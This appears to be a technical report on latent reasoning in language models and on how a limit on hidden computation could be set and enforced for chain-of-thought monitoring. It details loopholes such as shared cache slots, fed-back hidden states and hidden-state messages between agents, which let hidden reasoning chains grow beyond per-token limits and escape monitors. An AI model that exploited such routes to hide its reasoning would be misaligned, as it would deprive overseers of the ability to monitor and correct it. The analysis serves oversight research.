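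A developer with the weights can raise even a maximum fixed in training by training the model further with more loops. This requires computation and risks the instability that led Zhu and colleagues to cut Ouro's loops, whereas raising Huginn's limit doesn't require that computation or carry that risk.

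## Models that alternate hidden steps with written steps

A looped transformer returns to text after every token. Other models make several full passes on internal numbers before they write again, and their operators can count these latent steps. An early example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built at Meta from the small language model GPT-2. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes the model.

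### How Coconut works

In text mode, Coconut works like any other language model. After the question, the program inserts a marker that starts latent mode, in which the final hidden state of each pass becomes the next input. After a fixed number of these latent steps, the program inserts a second marker and the model goes back to writing. Hao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to determine when to end latent mode, which worked about as well.

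Training replaces written steps with latent steps in stages. For a word problem with a three-step solution, the model first learns from the full written solution. Two latent steps then replace the first written step, four replace the first two, and six replace all three. Only the remaining text counts toward the training error, so a latent step is useful if it helps the model predict that text, even if it doesn't resemble the written step it replaced. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six latent steps and the additional pass needed to begin the answer create a hidden chain of about 7 × 12 = 84 layers.

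The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Coconut's token counts include its six latent steps. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about made-up categories, where the model must follow a chain of statements such as "every lempus is a zhorpus". ProsQA has more dead ends than ProntoQA.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25) | 98.8 (93) | 77.5 (49) |
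| Coconut | 34.1 (8) | 99.8 (9) | 97.0 (14) |
| Same stages, but no latent steps | 21.6 (2) | 99.9 (3) | 95.5 (8) |
| Training on answers alone | 16.5 (2) | 93.8 (3) | 76.7 (8) |

Coconut trailed written reasoning by about 9 points on mathematics and beat it by almost 20 on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a kind of parallel search, in which a hidden state represents several possible paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. When they made the model write after one hidden step in one puzzle, it gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two hidden steps, it gave 87% to a category on a different branch.

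The third row casts doubt on this explanation. A model that went through the same training stages without latent steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so the training accounts for nearly all the gain. Latent steps made a large difference only in mathematics, where they raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%.

### Rules for switching

Coconut's standard version does all of its reasoning in hidden steps and writes only the answer. Later systems keep some of the reasoning in text, so they need a rule for when to switch between hidden and written steps.

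*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) switches between hidden and written steps based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions for the next token are and is zero when the model is certain. The entropy at the first step of each stretch, hidden or written, sets a reference level. The program switches from hidden steps to text as soon as entropy falls below that level. It switches back when entropy rises above the reference level, but only after a minimum number of written tokens. The system needs no extra training. Its hidden steps use averaged tokens, as in Soft Thinking, so whether they count as readable is disputed.

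*Beyond Tokens*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues, describes DyLaR, in which the model writes a token at each step where entropy is below 0.1 and otherwise takes a latent step. If one token has a probability of 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.098, so the model writes only when the most likely token has a probability of roughly 98% or more. For a latent step, DyLaR starts with an average of token embeddings and adds corrections to bring it closer to the hidden state. Feeding the raw hidden state into a model that had not been trained for it gave an accuracy of zero.

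HRPO, short for hybrid reasoning policy optimization, doesn't switch at all. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, have the model write a token at every step of its reasoning, but the next input blends that token with an average of all the tokens it was considering:

next input = *a* × token + √(1 − *a*²) × *i* × average

Here *a* and *i* are gates between 0 and 1 that the model learns. Training starts with *a* close to 1, so the token dominates at first and the average contributes more later. Even at *a* = 0.9, the average can have a weight of up to √0.19 ≈ 0.44. The blending happens at every token, so there are no separate stretches of hidden steps whose length a rule could limit.

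In the fourth system, Switch, the model controls when latent steps start and end. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds one token that starts a run of latent steps and another that ends it, and trains the model to use them, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. As in Coconut, each latent step feeds the final hidden state back into the model.

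The table compares each system with written reasoning on the same base model. HRPO's comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| System | Limit on a hidden stretch | Tests and model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiReasoning | None on length, but an optional cap on the number of switches | Five mathematics and science tests, Qwen3-8B | 78.9% → 80.9% | 57–79% more accuracy per token on tight budgets |
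| DyLaR | None | Four mathematics and science tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% → 79.3% | 15% fewer |
| DyLaR | None | Four knowledge tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2% → 53.2% | 9% fewer |
| HRPO | No separate stretches | Five knowledge tests, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7% → 38.0% | Shorter answers |
| Switch | At least 4 steps, and at most 16 in training | MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 80.6% → 79.3% | 17% fewer |

These differences are small, and some are uncertain. A second training run of Switch, which Yang and colleagues used for most of their analysis, scored only 72.6%. SwiReasoning's largest gain was on hard programming problems, from 43.2% to 61.4%, but those percentages are consistent with a test of only 44 problems, which would mean it solved eight more. Using fewer tokens also doesn't always produce a faster answer. According to Lv and colleagues, DyLaR's extra calculations add about 5% to the average inference time.

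None of the four sets a firm limit on hidden computation. Switch comes closest, but its latent states stay in the key-value cache, so two stretches of 16 steps could form a chain of about 32 passes. *LaTER* (2026) uses the cache this way by design, with a model that reasons in latent steps first and then draws on the stored states as it writes out its reasoning.

*SpiralThinker* (2025) has the most regular pattern. It replaces every other written step with a fixed number of latent tokens and refines them over a fixed number of rounds, so one could state in advance how much hidden work comes between two written steps, although the cache is a loophole here too.

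### One problem, step by step

Suppose a model using SwiReasoning gets this problem from GSM8K. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solved 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend on them?

The entropies below are invented. The model must stay in text for at least 10 tokens before switching to latent steps, a minimum chosen to keep the example short. Shi and colleagues found that 512 worked best. The model can switch from latent steps to text at most four times.

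| Mode | Entropy | What the program does | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1.5 | Sets the reference to 1.5 | Nothing |
| Latent | 1.7 | Stays latent, since entropy is above the reference | Nothing |
| Latent | 0.9 | Switches to text and resets the reference to 0.9 | Nothing |
| Text | 1.2 | Stays in text, since the model has written only two tokens | "Three crosswords" |
| Text | 1.4 | Switches to latent steps at the end of the sentence and resets the reference to 1.4 | "at 10 minutes each take 30 minutes." |
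| Latent, several steps | 1.4 to 1.8 | Stays latent | Nothing |
| Latent | 0.4 | Switches to text for the second time, which is half the cap, so it inserts a marker to end the reasoning | Nothing |
| Text | 0.1 | Lets the model answer | "She spent 70 minutes." |

The reader sees the 30 and the 70 but not the 40 minutes of sudoku that connect them. If the model switches more times than the cap allows, the program inserts "The final answer is" and allows only a few more tokens. This stops the model from switching forever, but a single hidden stretch can still last as long as entropy stays high.

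A developer could print the most likely token at each latent step, as Lv and colleagues did for DyLaR. They asked which planet weighs more than all the others combined. Ordinary written reasoning included the fact that Jupiter has about 2.5 times the mass of the other planets together. DyLaR's printout is mostly readable, though it includes the phrase "we the Sun is not a planet". It includes the point that most of the solar system's mass outside the Sun is in Jupiter and the conclusion that the answer must be Jupiter, but not the 2.5 figure.

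These systems alternate between hidden and written steps to improve accuracy or shorten answers. SwiReasoning and DyLaR write steps out when the model is confident and hide them when it is weighing alternatives. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) trains a model to do the same by inserting hidden steps wherever its confidence in the next token is low. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that also process images. Someone monitoring an agent would often want the reverse, because the model's confidence is likely to be low when it chooses between two plans. None of these rules requires the text to state a goal or a commitment. A rule for agents would have to require writing at events such as choosing a subgoal or calling a tool, however confident the model is.

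### Accuracy as latent steps increase

If accuracy keeps rising as a model takes more latent steps, a tight limit on those steps sacrifices a lot of accuracy. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose steadily over the short range that Hao and colleagues tested, from zero latent steps per written step to one and then two (six in total).

Later work found that the curve soon flattens or turns down. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues studied six small models that take a preset number of latent steps. They checked what each model would have answered after every step and found that, on many problems, later steps overturned a correct answer. They then trained a small predictor to estimate, from the hidden states so far, how much more progress the model was likely to make, and used it to decide how many more steps to allow. This raised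 accuracy in every setting and cut latent computation by up to 29%. The largest gain was 7.2 points, on a set of arithmetic problems where Coconut went from 71.7% to 78.9%.

In Switch, almost all of the useful work seems to happen in the first latent step. Yang and colleagues found that, from immediately after the latent stretch opened, the model gave a probability close to 100% to closing it at each of the four steps. The stretch continued only because the program forced it to. Limiting each stretch to one or two latent steps might therefore reduce this model's performance very little, although the researchers didn't train a version with that limit.

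In SwiReasoning, Shi and colleagues varied the minimum number of tokens Qwen3-1.7B had to write before it could return to latent steps. Average accuracy was 61.1% with a minimum of 64 tokens, 61.0% with 128, 61.3% with 256, 62.9% with 512 and 61.7% with 1,024. Making the model write for longer didn't hurt accuracy, and a fairly long minimum may have helped.

Chen and colleagues interrupted a model's latent steps partway through a logic puzzle, converted its hidden state into the single most likely token, added that token to the context and let the latent steps continue. This markedly delayed the model's progress toward the right answer. Changing the hidden state by a similar amount, without forcing a choice of token, did much less harm. A forced checkpoint can therefore set a model back if it comes before the model has reached any conclusion. But this model had never trained with interruptions,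 and one token holds far less information than a written sentence.

A ban on latent steps would mainly make models slower. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports a test in which one latent method reached 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, and the paper's own method reached 97% at 3.9 times the speed. On harder problems, hiding all the reasoning greatly reduces accuracy. When Yang and colleagues applied Coconut and two similar methods to Qwen3-8B, the models wrote only about 10 tokens per problem and scored between 46.6% and 53.6% on MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for written reasoning.

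A tight limit seems to reduce these models' performance only slightly, but mostly because they gain little from extra latent steps. Better training could make those steps more useful. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), models traced a path backwards through a graph, where each step depends on the one before. Models trained only on the final answer could manage only a few steps. Models trained with an added component that had to predict each intermediate step managed several times more. A limit that has little effect on current models could therefore reduce the performance of models trained this way much more.

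### Do models use their latent steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this by stopping models early. They trained models with Coconut and with CODI, a related method that teaches a model's hidden states to match those of a version that reasons in writing. Each model normally took six latent steps. They ended latent mode after zero to five steps and checked whether the answer matched the one given after all six.

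On GSM8K, the GPT-2 version of Coconut needed an average of 69% of its latent steps, or about four of the six, before its answer stopped changing. CODI needed 54%, and a model that reasoned in writing needed 99% of its written steps. On the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models could almost always give their final answer with no latent steps, while the writing model needed about half of its steps on ProntoQA and nearly all of them on ProsQA.

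This seems to contradict Hao and colleagues, who found that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA rose as they increased the number of latent steps from zero to six. But Hao and colleagues had the model write out the rest of its reasoning after the latent steps, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe made it answer straight away. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a model with fewer latent steps had to write more, which gave it more chances to invent a false link. The rise may therefore show that writing hurt this small model, not that latent steps helped it.

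Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in latent steps. Because each model had all three modes, differences in training couldn't affect the comparison. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better with latent steps than with an immediate answer, and for CODI the two modes differed by at most 0.4 points. On GSM8K, written reasoning still did better than latent reasoning.

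Another way to test whether a model uses its latent steps is to replace their contents. Yang and colleagues did this with Switch on problems where the model had used latent steps and answered correctly. Replacing each hidden state with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33%, which they take as evidence that the latent steps are important. But accuracy was still 90% with a random vector of the same size, and 81% when the latent steps were skipped. If the specific contents were essential, random vectors should have lowered accuracy far more. The drop with zeros may mostly show that the model can't handle such an unusual input. The sample may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with only 21 problems.

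*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result for four models that reason about images. In each model, replacing the latent tokens with at least one kind of uninformative substitute left accuracy about the same. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models through training and found that their answers became less responsive to changes in the required reasoning path once no written steps remained, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

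If a model barely uses its latent steps, limiting them doesn't hurt its performance, but it doesn't make the model easier to monitor either. The model must be reaching its answer within its ordinary passes, which the limit doesn't affect. Such a result is also weak evidence of what a model could do if it learned to use the steps well.

### Reading the latent steps

When models do use their latent steps, researchers can sometimes read them. For each hidden state, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten tokens the model would have been most likely to write at that point. They then searched these lists for a known correct solution, working backwards from the answer and requiring each number to appear before any result that depended on it.

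Coconut's latent steps on Carmen's problem are unusually clear. The first list includes 3 and 10, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth includes 5 and 8, the fifth has 40 at the top, and the last has 70. A developer with access to the hidden states could therefore recover the 40 minutes that a reader of the text would miss.

When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 93% of the time, if it could also take numbers directly from the question. For CODI and for versions built on the larger Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was 65% to 71%. Solutions borrowed from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so the lists weren't long enough to contain just any solution. When the model's answer was wrong, the search still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, but a wrong solution was represented more strongly.

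Because a monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that infers a candidate calculation for each latent step and tests it by changing a number in the question. If the model is computing 5 × 8, changing the 8 to a 9 should change the decoded 40 to 45. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a solution for 93% of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when every step had to pass all three. It worked much worse on wrong answers and on the Llama version of Coconut.

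*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) cautions that a latent step may be readable without affecting the answer, because a model can reach the answer by a shortcut through the question or the cache. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method partly addresses this by showing that the decoded numbers depend on the question, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on those numbers.

If latent steps were reliably readable, developers could allow longer hidden stretches and monitor the decoded steps along with the text, but they can't count on this yet. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn latent reasoning in other ways may be harder to read. Readability also falls as problems get longer, so the long hidden chains that a depth limit is meant to prevent appear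 to be the hardest to decode. In the workshop version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, the search found a complete solution in 99% of Coconut's correct answers to two-step problems but only 38% for five-step problems, a figure based on just 13 cases.

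## Hidden state that travels past the text

A model can write a readable token after every few hidden steps and still build a hidden chain thousands of steps long. This happens when internal numbers from late in one token's computation reach an early stage of the next token's, so the chain continues without passing through the text. Looped models can do this by sharing cache space between loops, and the full-bandwidth transformer is designed to do it. DiffusionGemma similarly passes internal numbers between revisions of a draft, but it passes only text from one finished draft to the next.

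### Ten loops and five cache slots

In an ordinary transformer, reading from the cache only moves information to higher layers. A looped model keeps this property if it stores separate keys and values for each loop, because loop 3 then reads only what loop 3 stored. But separate storage takes more memory, as *LoopCoder-v2* points out, which gives developers a reason to share space between loops.

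Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn. They gave the repeated block a fixed number of cache slots, *k*, and had loop *i* read and write slot *i* mod *k* (the remainder when *i* is divided by *k*). When the slots run out, later loops overwrite earlier ones. With ten loops and five slots, each slot changes hands once:

| Slot | First written by | Overwritten by | First read at the next token by |
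|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | Loop 1 |
| 2 | Loop 2 | Loop 7 | Loop 2 |
| 3 | Loop 3 | Loop 8 | Loop 3 |
| 4 | Loop 4 | Loop 9 | Loop 4 |
| 0 | Loop 5 | Loop 10 | Loop 5 |

The next token's first loop therefore reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. The chain can continue from loop 1 to loop 6 of that token, then into the first loop of the token after it. Each new token adds five loops, so the longest chain over *T* tokens is 10 + 5(*T* − 1) loops. For 1,000 tokens that is 5,005 loops, although no token runs more than ten. The tokens themselves could be filler, since the chain runs through the cache.

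More generally, a model with *r* loops and *k* slots can add *k* × ⌊(*r* − 1)/*k*⌋ loops to the chain per token, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 32 loops and four slots, Huginn could add 28 loops, or 112 layers, per token. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 112,000 layers long, compared with the 132 layers the model runs for each token.

This extra depth builds up only while the model generates text. When it reads a prompt in parallel, every token finishes loop 1 before any token reaches loop 6, so slot 1 doesn't yet hold a later result.

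To save computation, Geiping and colleagues also tested starting each token from the previous token's final hidden state instead of from random numbers. This reduced the average number of loops per token by one or two. It also lets the chain of hidden computation continue from one token to the next, so at ten loops per token, the chain reaches 10,000 loops over 1,000 tokens.

The other stops looping once the prediction has settled. If one token stops after loop 6 and the next goes on to loop 8, the cache has no loop 8 entry for the first token, so the model reads that token's deepest entry instead. This fallback is harmless because loop 8 reads from loop 6. But if every loop reads the deepest entry, loop 1 reads from loop 10 and the chain gains nine loops per token.

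*Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) describes a lookup of this kind, which retrieves the most recent stored step from the same position in a four-step cycle. Early stopping reduced the average number of steps on one image benchmark from 25.4 to 18.1. A count of steps per token would suggest that hidden computation had fallen, even if the lookup let the chain grow with every token.

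Sharing slots had no measurable effect on Huginn's conversation scores. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, it scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.66 with a full cache at 32 loops, with standard errors of about 0.4. The main effect of banning sharing would therefore be higher memory use, about eight times as much for Huginn's repeated block. The scores don't show whether Huginn used the extra depth. It wasn't trained with shared slots, and a model that was might learn to use them.

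Some ways of sharing slots are safe. With ten loops and five slots, loops 1 to 5 could each keep their own slot, and loops 6 to 10 could all read the fifth slot without overwriting it. Each loop would then read only what it or an earlier loop had written, and the limit of ten loops would hold for the whole text.

### Feeding the top layer back to the bottom

The full-bandwidth transformer introduced earlier doesn't need a shared cache, because it passes hidden state directly from each token to the next. Wang and colleagues combine the model's top-layer state with the embedding of the token it has just written:

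next input = (*A* × hidden state) ⊙ σ(*B* × token embedding)

Here *A* and *B* are grids of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the written token only scales each part of it. In a 24-layer model, the hidden chain can be 24,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens.

Training such a model exactly would mean processing each text one token at a time, which is very slow. Wang and colleagues instead run the model over the whole text several times. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each position also receives the top-layer state that the first pass computed for the previous position, and a third pass uses the second pass's states in the same way. Each pass still processes all positions in parallel, and each extra pass carries the feedback one token further.

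The first 75% of training used a single pass. The rest used mostly two passes, with three passes for 3% of the training batches. With these three-pass batches, the model's prediction error stayed flat through 30 feedback steps, whereas a model trained without them became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Each text also began with a stretch of random length without feedback, so that the model learned to switch from an ordinary prompt to its own fused inputs.

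The table shows how much the feedback helped after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Scores are percentages, and the two programming tests allow three attempts per problem.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K (math) | MATH-500 (math) | HumanEval (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 200 billion | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 200 billion | 64.5 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 38.4 |
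| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 200 billion | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Text only | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 400 billion | 67.9 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 40.5 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 400 billion | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 |
| Text only | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

At 200 billion tokens, the full-bandwidth model scores 4.3 points higher on average than the text-only model. Almost half of that gain remains when the feedback is switched off, so a developer under a strict limit could train with feedback and then run the model without it. At 400 billion tokens the advantage is only 1.1 points, although running the prompt through the model a second time raises it to 2.4. These comparisons somewhat favor feedback, because the full-bandwidth models in the table used 28% more computation in pretraining and three passes throughout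 the later stages.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on mixture-of-experts models and found a smaller benefit. At 1.6 billion parameters, a model with this design matched an ordinary model trained on 18% more text. But running two passes for the last quarter of training adds about 25% to the training computation, so training an ordinary model on the extra text would have taken less computation.

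Their own design lets each part of each layer read the previous token's results from its own depth and from deeper layers. It matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as much text. On 17 tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 45.1% without feedback, 46.3% with the full-bandwidth design and 47.0% with the new one. But Xiong and colleagues also found that a larger ordinary model does about as well for the same training computation. A strict limit would therefore reduce performance most where developers are short of training text or must keep the model small, and little where they can build a bigger one. All of this evidence comes from small models, however, and Wang and colleagues expect larger ones to benefit more.

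Users of a full-bandwidth model may also see less of its reasoning. Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state held intermediate results that the models would otherwise have had to write down. The effect on length was weaker after tuning on ordinary written solutions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and suggest building tools that read the hidden states directly.

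Another of their experiments suggests that the models don't yet use very long hidden chains. They took four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's cache from the written text with a few parallel passes. Three passes reproduced the keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the model then predicted the same next token 99.88% of the time. A fourth pass helped slightly, but further passes made little difference.

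A hidden chain of three passes was therefore enough to recover almost everything the model had computed, even though the architecture allowed a chain of about 420 passes. This may be because training never used more than three passes. Reinforcement learning on long solutions could teach a model to use longer chains, so a rule that relied on this result would need a new test after each round of training.

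### A draft with up to 48 revisions

Each time DiffusionGemma revises its 256-token draft, it assigns a probability to every possible token at every position. The prediction at each position can use the tokens at all the others, including later ones. The software keeps the tokens predicted with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with random ones. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* notes that a kept token can still be replaced later if new context makes it less likely.

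At every revision, the model carries forward vectors based on averages of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. These vectors can hold alternatives that the visible draft doesn't show.

Hidden state can't carry over from a finished draft to the next one. Engels and colleagues explain that the software adds the finished text to the prompt and starts the next draft from random tokens, with the hidden averages reset to zero. The bound on hidden depth therefore stays the same however many drafts an answer needs. If the averages count as readable, the bound falls by a factor of about 26.

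The case for the lower figure starts from the earlier finding that the model needs only a few likely tokens from each average. Engels and colleagues examined those tokens by running the model on 800 prompts from real users. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, more than 85% matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text, even at the first revisions. When they kept the top eight tokens at each position, many in the later revisions had no such match. The model was usually almost certain of its first choice by then, so the other seven were probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

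They also ran a set of monitoring tests. In some, a monitor had to tell from the model's text whether a change to the prompt had affected the model's answer. In others, it had to find evidence of a step that every correct solution needs. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder. But the responses ran over many drafts, and reasoning has to pass through text between drafts, so the result is weak evidence about what could stay hidden within a single draft. The tests also provided no evidence about misbehavior, because the model never misbehaved in the one suitable test.

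The hardest thing to follow was how the model reached its answers. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the third revision, its predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. It then settled on 9, filled in the reasoning and corrected the answer to 8, which is right if 400 doesn't count. A reader of the finished text would see an answer followed by its explanation, and couldn't tell that the model had worked out the explanation before the final answer.

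In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 didn't appear in the answer.

A monitor could have caught both of these by reading the intermediate predictions, but together they are 128 times as long as the finished draft. Eight tokens at each of 256 positions come to 2,048 tokens per revision, or 32,768 over 16 revisions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reading them all would make monitoring more expensive.

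They also warn that calling the averages interpretable could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless. The averages may be readable only because of how this model was built and trained, and future models may use much longer drafts. Their evidence is a good reason to worry less about DiffusionGemma, but not to exempt text diffusion models in general from a depth limit.

A developer could also enforce the restriction by having the software discard all but the eight most likely tokens at each revision. This would not lower scores on the tests that Engels and colleagues ran. Scores tended to fall when they kept fewer tokens, so passing on a single token at each position, with no averages, would probably lower scores somewhat.

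### Limits that cover a whole run

These designs differ in whether a hidden chain can repeat layers that it has already climbed. Suppose each token runs at most *H* layers. If every hidden link leads to a higher layer, no chain can be longer than *H*, however much the model writes. But if some link lets the chain repeat *g* layers at every new token, then over *T* tokens the chain can reach

*H* + *g* × (*T* − 1)

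The same formula works for loops. The table applies it to a run of 1,000 tokens:

| Design | Hidden computation between outputs | Longest hidden chain over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten loops, separate cache for each loop | 10 loops per token | 10 loops |
| Ten loops, five shared slots | 10 loops per token | 5,005 loops |
| Ten loops, each token starting from the last one's final state | 10 loops per token | 10,000 loops |
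| Full-bandwidth transformer with 24 layers | 24 layers per token | 24,000 layers |
| DiffusionGemma, counting its averages as opaque | 48 passes per draft | 48 passes |

A limit on hidden computation per token would treat the three ten-loop designs as identical. It would also allow the full-bandwidth transformer, which runs no more layers per token than an ordinary model. DiffusionGemma does far more hidden computation between outputs than an ordinary model, but the total stays fixed because it keeps no hidden state after a draft ends.

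The repeated stretch can be short. In Xiong and colleagues' design, part of a layer can read the result from the same depth at the previous token. That link alone would add only one step per token, but the chain would still grow as long as the model kept writing.

Blocking one route for hidden state may also leave another open. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the model runs several hidden "thought" steps after each written token and feeds the last one into the next token's computation. With three such steps, each token takes four passes, so 1,000 tokens could form a chain of 4,000 passes. Removing the feedback wouldn't be enough to prevent such a chain, because later tokens could still read the thought steps' entries in the cache.

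A rule therefore has to cover all hidden state that one step passes to a later one, including cache entries, starting states, fed-back states and any memory that one agent passes to another. A developer could comply by removing every link that lets a chain repeat layers, or by keeping those links but regularly discarding all hidden states and rebuilding the cache from the written text alone. Discarding and rebuilding every 100 tokens would limit the ten-loop model with five slots to about 500 loops, and the full-bandwidth transformer to about 100 passes.

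The full-bandwidth transformer is already suited to such resets because it learned in training to switch from plain text to fused inputs at any point. But each reset would discard whatever the model had kept only in its hidden state, and rereading the text would take extra computation. The resulting loss of accuracy is unknown, but it would probably be larger for a model that had learned to rely on long hidden chains.

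## Agent teams that share text or hidden states

A limit on hidden computation within one model can fail when several models work together, because one agent may continue from another's internal states. Agents that exchange only text avoid this problem. Experiments that compare written and hidden messages give a rough idea of what agents lose under this restriction.

### A day of work by a small team

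Suppose a planner and two workers spend a day moving an online shop to a new payment service and store what they learn in a long-term memory. In each of 20 rounds, the planner reads the memory and assigns tasks, one worker changes the code while the other writes tests, and both workers save their results to the memory.

If the agents are ordinary transformers and their plans, messages, summaries and memories are all text, the longest chain of hidden computation in a whole day of work is one forward pass.

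Now suppose the workers save their final hidden states to the memory and feed them into the bottom of the model in the next round. The second round continues the first round's hidden computation, and after 20 rounds the chain is 20 passes long. If the planner also reads these states and sends its own to the workers, each round adds two passes. The workers run side by side, so the second worker doesn't lengthen the chain. Latent steps multiply all these figures:

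| What the agents exchange as hidden states | Ordinary transformer | 40 latent steps per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 pass | 40 passes |
| Worker memories only | 20 passes | 800 passes |
| Plans, messages and memories | 40 passes | 1,600 passes |

A hidden message between agents lengthens the chain of hidden computation only when it carries results from late layers to early layers. Copies of an ordinary transformer can therefore share key-value caches and keep the chain within one forward pass.

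### Passing a cache instead of a message

LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), lets agents share hidden states instead of text. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all copies of one model, work on a question in turn. Each of the first three takes a fixed number of latent steps, then passes its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own cache. Only the solver writes text. At 40 latent steps per agent, the model makes about 120 passes in sequence before the solver starts writing.

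LatentMAS needs no training. Before each latent step, it multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which should make the state more like an ordinary input. The table compares LatentMAS with a team that has the same four roles but writes its messages in text. Both teams use the open model Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Accuracy, text → hidden (%) | Tokens, text → hidden | Seconds per run, text → hidden |
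|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 92.3 → 93.8 | 2,324 → 860 | 1,739 → 543 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75.0 → 75.3 | 4,260 → 1,555 | 1,923 → 928 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.5 → 74.6 | 3,695 → 1,164 | 3,628 → 1,275 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 43.4 → 45.5 | 17,986 → 4,571 | 5,771 → 854 |
| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 53.3 → 53.3 | 45,088 → 8,699 | 3,150 → 820 |

Across all their models and tests, Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text teams and used 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Accuracy improved much less. On Qwen3-8B, the gain averaged 1.3 points over nine tests.

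In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of team with 20 latent steps per agent and got a very different result. They also tested a team whose later agents saw the earlier agents' instructions but none of their work. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Team without messages | 79.2 | 81.6 |
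| Team with text messages | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| LatentMAS | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| LatentMAS with zeros in place of its hidden states | 78.9 | 82.6 |

Both teams did worse with hidden messages than with no messages. Most of the loss was on programming, where LatentMAS often produced invalid code. On MBPP+, the larger model scored 26.5% with hidden messages and 78.8% with text.

For Qwen3-8B, the matrix seems to be the main cause, because accuracy rose to 81.5% without it. For Qwen3-4B, removing the matrix made little difference, but accuracy fell from 79.5% with one latent step to 64.3% with 80 steps. Zou and colleagues had found that the matrix helped and that accuracy peaked at 40 to 80 steps. They tuned their settings, while Yang and colleagues used the defaults, which may explain part of the disagreement.

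Even the text messages added only about 1.4 points. Every agent could see the whole question, so they had little to tell each other. A text-only team could skip most of its messages on such tests and save much of the time that LatentMAS saves.

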